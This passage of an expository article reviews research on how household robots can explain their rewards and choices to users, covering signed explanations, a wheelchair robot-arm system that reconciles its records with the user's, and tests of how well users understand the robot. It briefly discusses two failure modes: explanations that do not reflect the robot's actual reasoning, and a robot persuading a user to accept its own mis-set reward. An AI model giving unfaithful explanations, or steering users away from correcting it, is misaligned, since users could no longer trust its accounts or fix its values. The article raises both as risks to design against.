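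|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Signed explanations brought the reward close to the best possible in four of the five tasks. Adding more ranked trajectories stopped helping after a certain point, because none of them showed the new situations. Unsigned explanations led to much worse results on the dog task than no explanation, because the software learned that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them.

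The tests were simulations, and the proofs assume that the user's answers are always right. A real user might give up long before 64 comparisons. They might also know that the cat matters more than the cushion without knowing whether −5 is the right number.

### Explaining a surprise

Few people will inspect a robot's reward function, but many will ask for an explanation when it does something odd. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio. If the user asks why, "The cake needs to stay cool" is true but unhelpful, because the user already knows that and expected to find the cake in the fridge. They may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is cool outside. Or they may know both and still not want the cake on the patio.

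Expectation alignment tries to work out what the user expects before the robot acts. Spillner and colleagues instead have the robot wait until the user asks why, then answer with the belief the user is least likely to share. The robot records support for each of its facts and rules and picks the one with the least support. A fact gains support if the user stated it or saw it for themselves, and a rule gains support if the user follows it or accepts an action based on it. If the user has been in the kitchen but not outside, the robot will probably mention the temperature on the patio.

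The rules can include values and customs, so in principle this method could reveal a difference in rewards. But it treats silence as agreement. In the first kitchen, a robot with a spill penalty of 0.3 goes around the laptop every day, so the user has no reason to object. The method counts that silence as support for the wrong penalty, and when the robot carries coffee past the laptop in the second kitchen, its explanation may be about something else. Spillner and colleagues describe a design but have not tested it with users.

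Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system for a wheelchair with a robot arm, which helps people with severe motor impairments. "Model reconciliation" means finding and resolving differences between what the user and the robot believe. The user asks aloud why the robot can't do something, and a language model searches the robot's own records for one of these explanations:

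| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot does not know this kind of object | It has no record of pineapples |
| It knows the object but has not detected one here | It has not found the purple mug |
| It has not learned the action | It cannot cut an apple |
| It knows the action, but something is blocking it now | It must grasp a container before pouring |
| There is no difference | It can pick up the apple after all |

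The user can dispute the explanation. If the robot refuses an action because its record lists the microwave as closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!" The software then changes the record, which can make the action available. If the robot has missed a mug, a vision-language model searches the camera image for it and suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user steers the arm to the mug so the software can record the mug's position. Users cannot teach the robot new kinds of object or new actions this way, because that often takes an expert.

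Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, three times each. It correctly explained every failure to detect an object and 79% of blocked actions, and it gave good advice on recovering from a failure 78% of the time. Some errors came from names in the robot's records, such as the kitchen cabinet's IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the score for blocked actions to 92%. The researchers also demonstrated the system on the real robot, but they have not yet tested it with users.

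The system covers objects and actions, and Besch and colleagues leave conflicting goals for later work. It could therefore help a user find out whether a robot has mistaken the laptop for a magazine or lacks the skill to go around it, but not whether the robot's spill penalty is too low.

### Believing an explanation without understanding it

A clear explanation can leave the user confident but mistaken about what the robot will do next. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed people what a game-playing agent was paying attention to and how much reward of each type it expected. Seeing both helped people understand the agent significantly better than seeing no explanation, but it took a lot of mental effort. In some situations, the people who saw both predicted the agent's next action less accurately than any other group.

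Engineers can check understanding by asking people to predict the robot's behaviour, as Sanneman and Shah did, instead of asking whether the explanation was helpful. But the score they use for a demonstration can be generous:

score = 1 − (best reward − reward of the person's demonstration) / (best reward − worst reward)

In the first kitchen, the robot scores the direct route at −3, the detour at −3.2 and asking at −6.5. A user who wrongly predicts the detour gets 1 − 0.2/3.5 = 0.94, even though the robot will carry coffee over their laptop. For a household, it would be better to count how often people predict the robot's actual choice, especially when a wrong choice would matter to them.

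### Explanations that do not match the behaviour

A robot's explanation may also have little to do with why it acted. Besch and colleagues gave the same language model a photo and the user's question, but not the robot's records, and told it to answer as the robot. It was considerably less accurate in every test than when it had the records. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence about the robot unless the software takes it from the robot's own data.

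It is easiest to show the user what a robot is optimising when the robot uses a planner with a written reward, because the explanation can use the same scores the planner used to choose the route. REVEALE explains a learned reward directly, but a policy trained on that reward may not act in line with it. A vision-language-action model has no explicit reward to explain.

Counterfactual explanations are useful because the user can test them. If the explanation is that the robot would go around the laptop when the detour adds less than eight seconds, the user can move a chair so that it adds six. If the robot still carries the coffee past the laptop, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it goes around, the explanation correctly predicted this case, but it could still be wrong about other rooms.

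### Should the robot change, or the user?

A persuasive explanation could lead the user to accept the robot's reward when the robot ought to change. Sanneman and Shah describe a 2019 technique by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes that infers a person's reward from their actions and explains what seems to be missing from it. This makes sense if the person is learning a task with fixed rules. At home, the robot's reward should match the user's wishes, so a robot that used the technique to defend its low spill penalty would be correcting the user when it should be correcting its own reward.

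The cake example suggests how to avoid this. The robot should tell the user that the cake was too big for the fridge if they did not know, and change its rule if they dislike having food on the patio. Spillner and colleagues would let users change customs and preferences, but not basic safety rules. Letting users dispute an explanation, as the wheelchair system does, also helps, but a robot that always accepts the user's version will sometimes replace a correct fact with a false one.

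Explanations should therefore separate facts from preferences. The mug robot could say, "Going around cuts the spill risk from 5% to 1%. I treat that as worth eight seconds. What is it worth to you?" A user with a spill penalty of 1 would answer forty seconds, and the robot could use that answer to correct its weight.

Hearing "eight seconds" first might still lower the user's answer. Sanneman and colleagues measured how well people understood a given reward, not whether the explanation changed their own preferences, so their experiments do not show how large this effect would be. Merker and colleagues found that naming a feature changed what people emphasised in their demonstrations, which is some reason for caution. The robot could avoid the problem by giving the two risks, asking how long the user would wait, and only then revealing its own figure.
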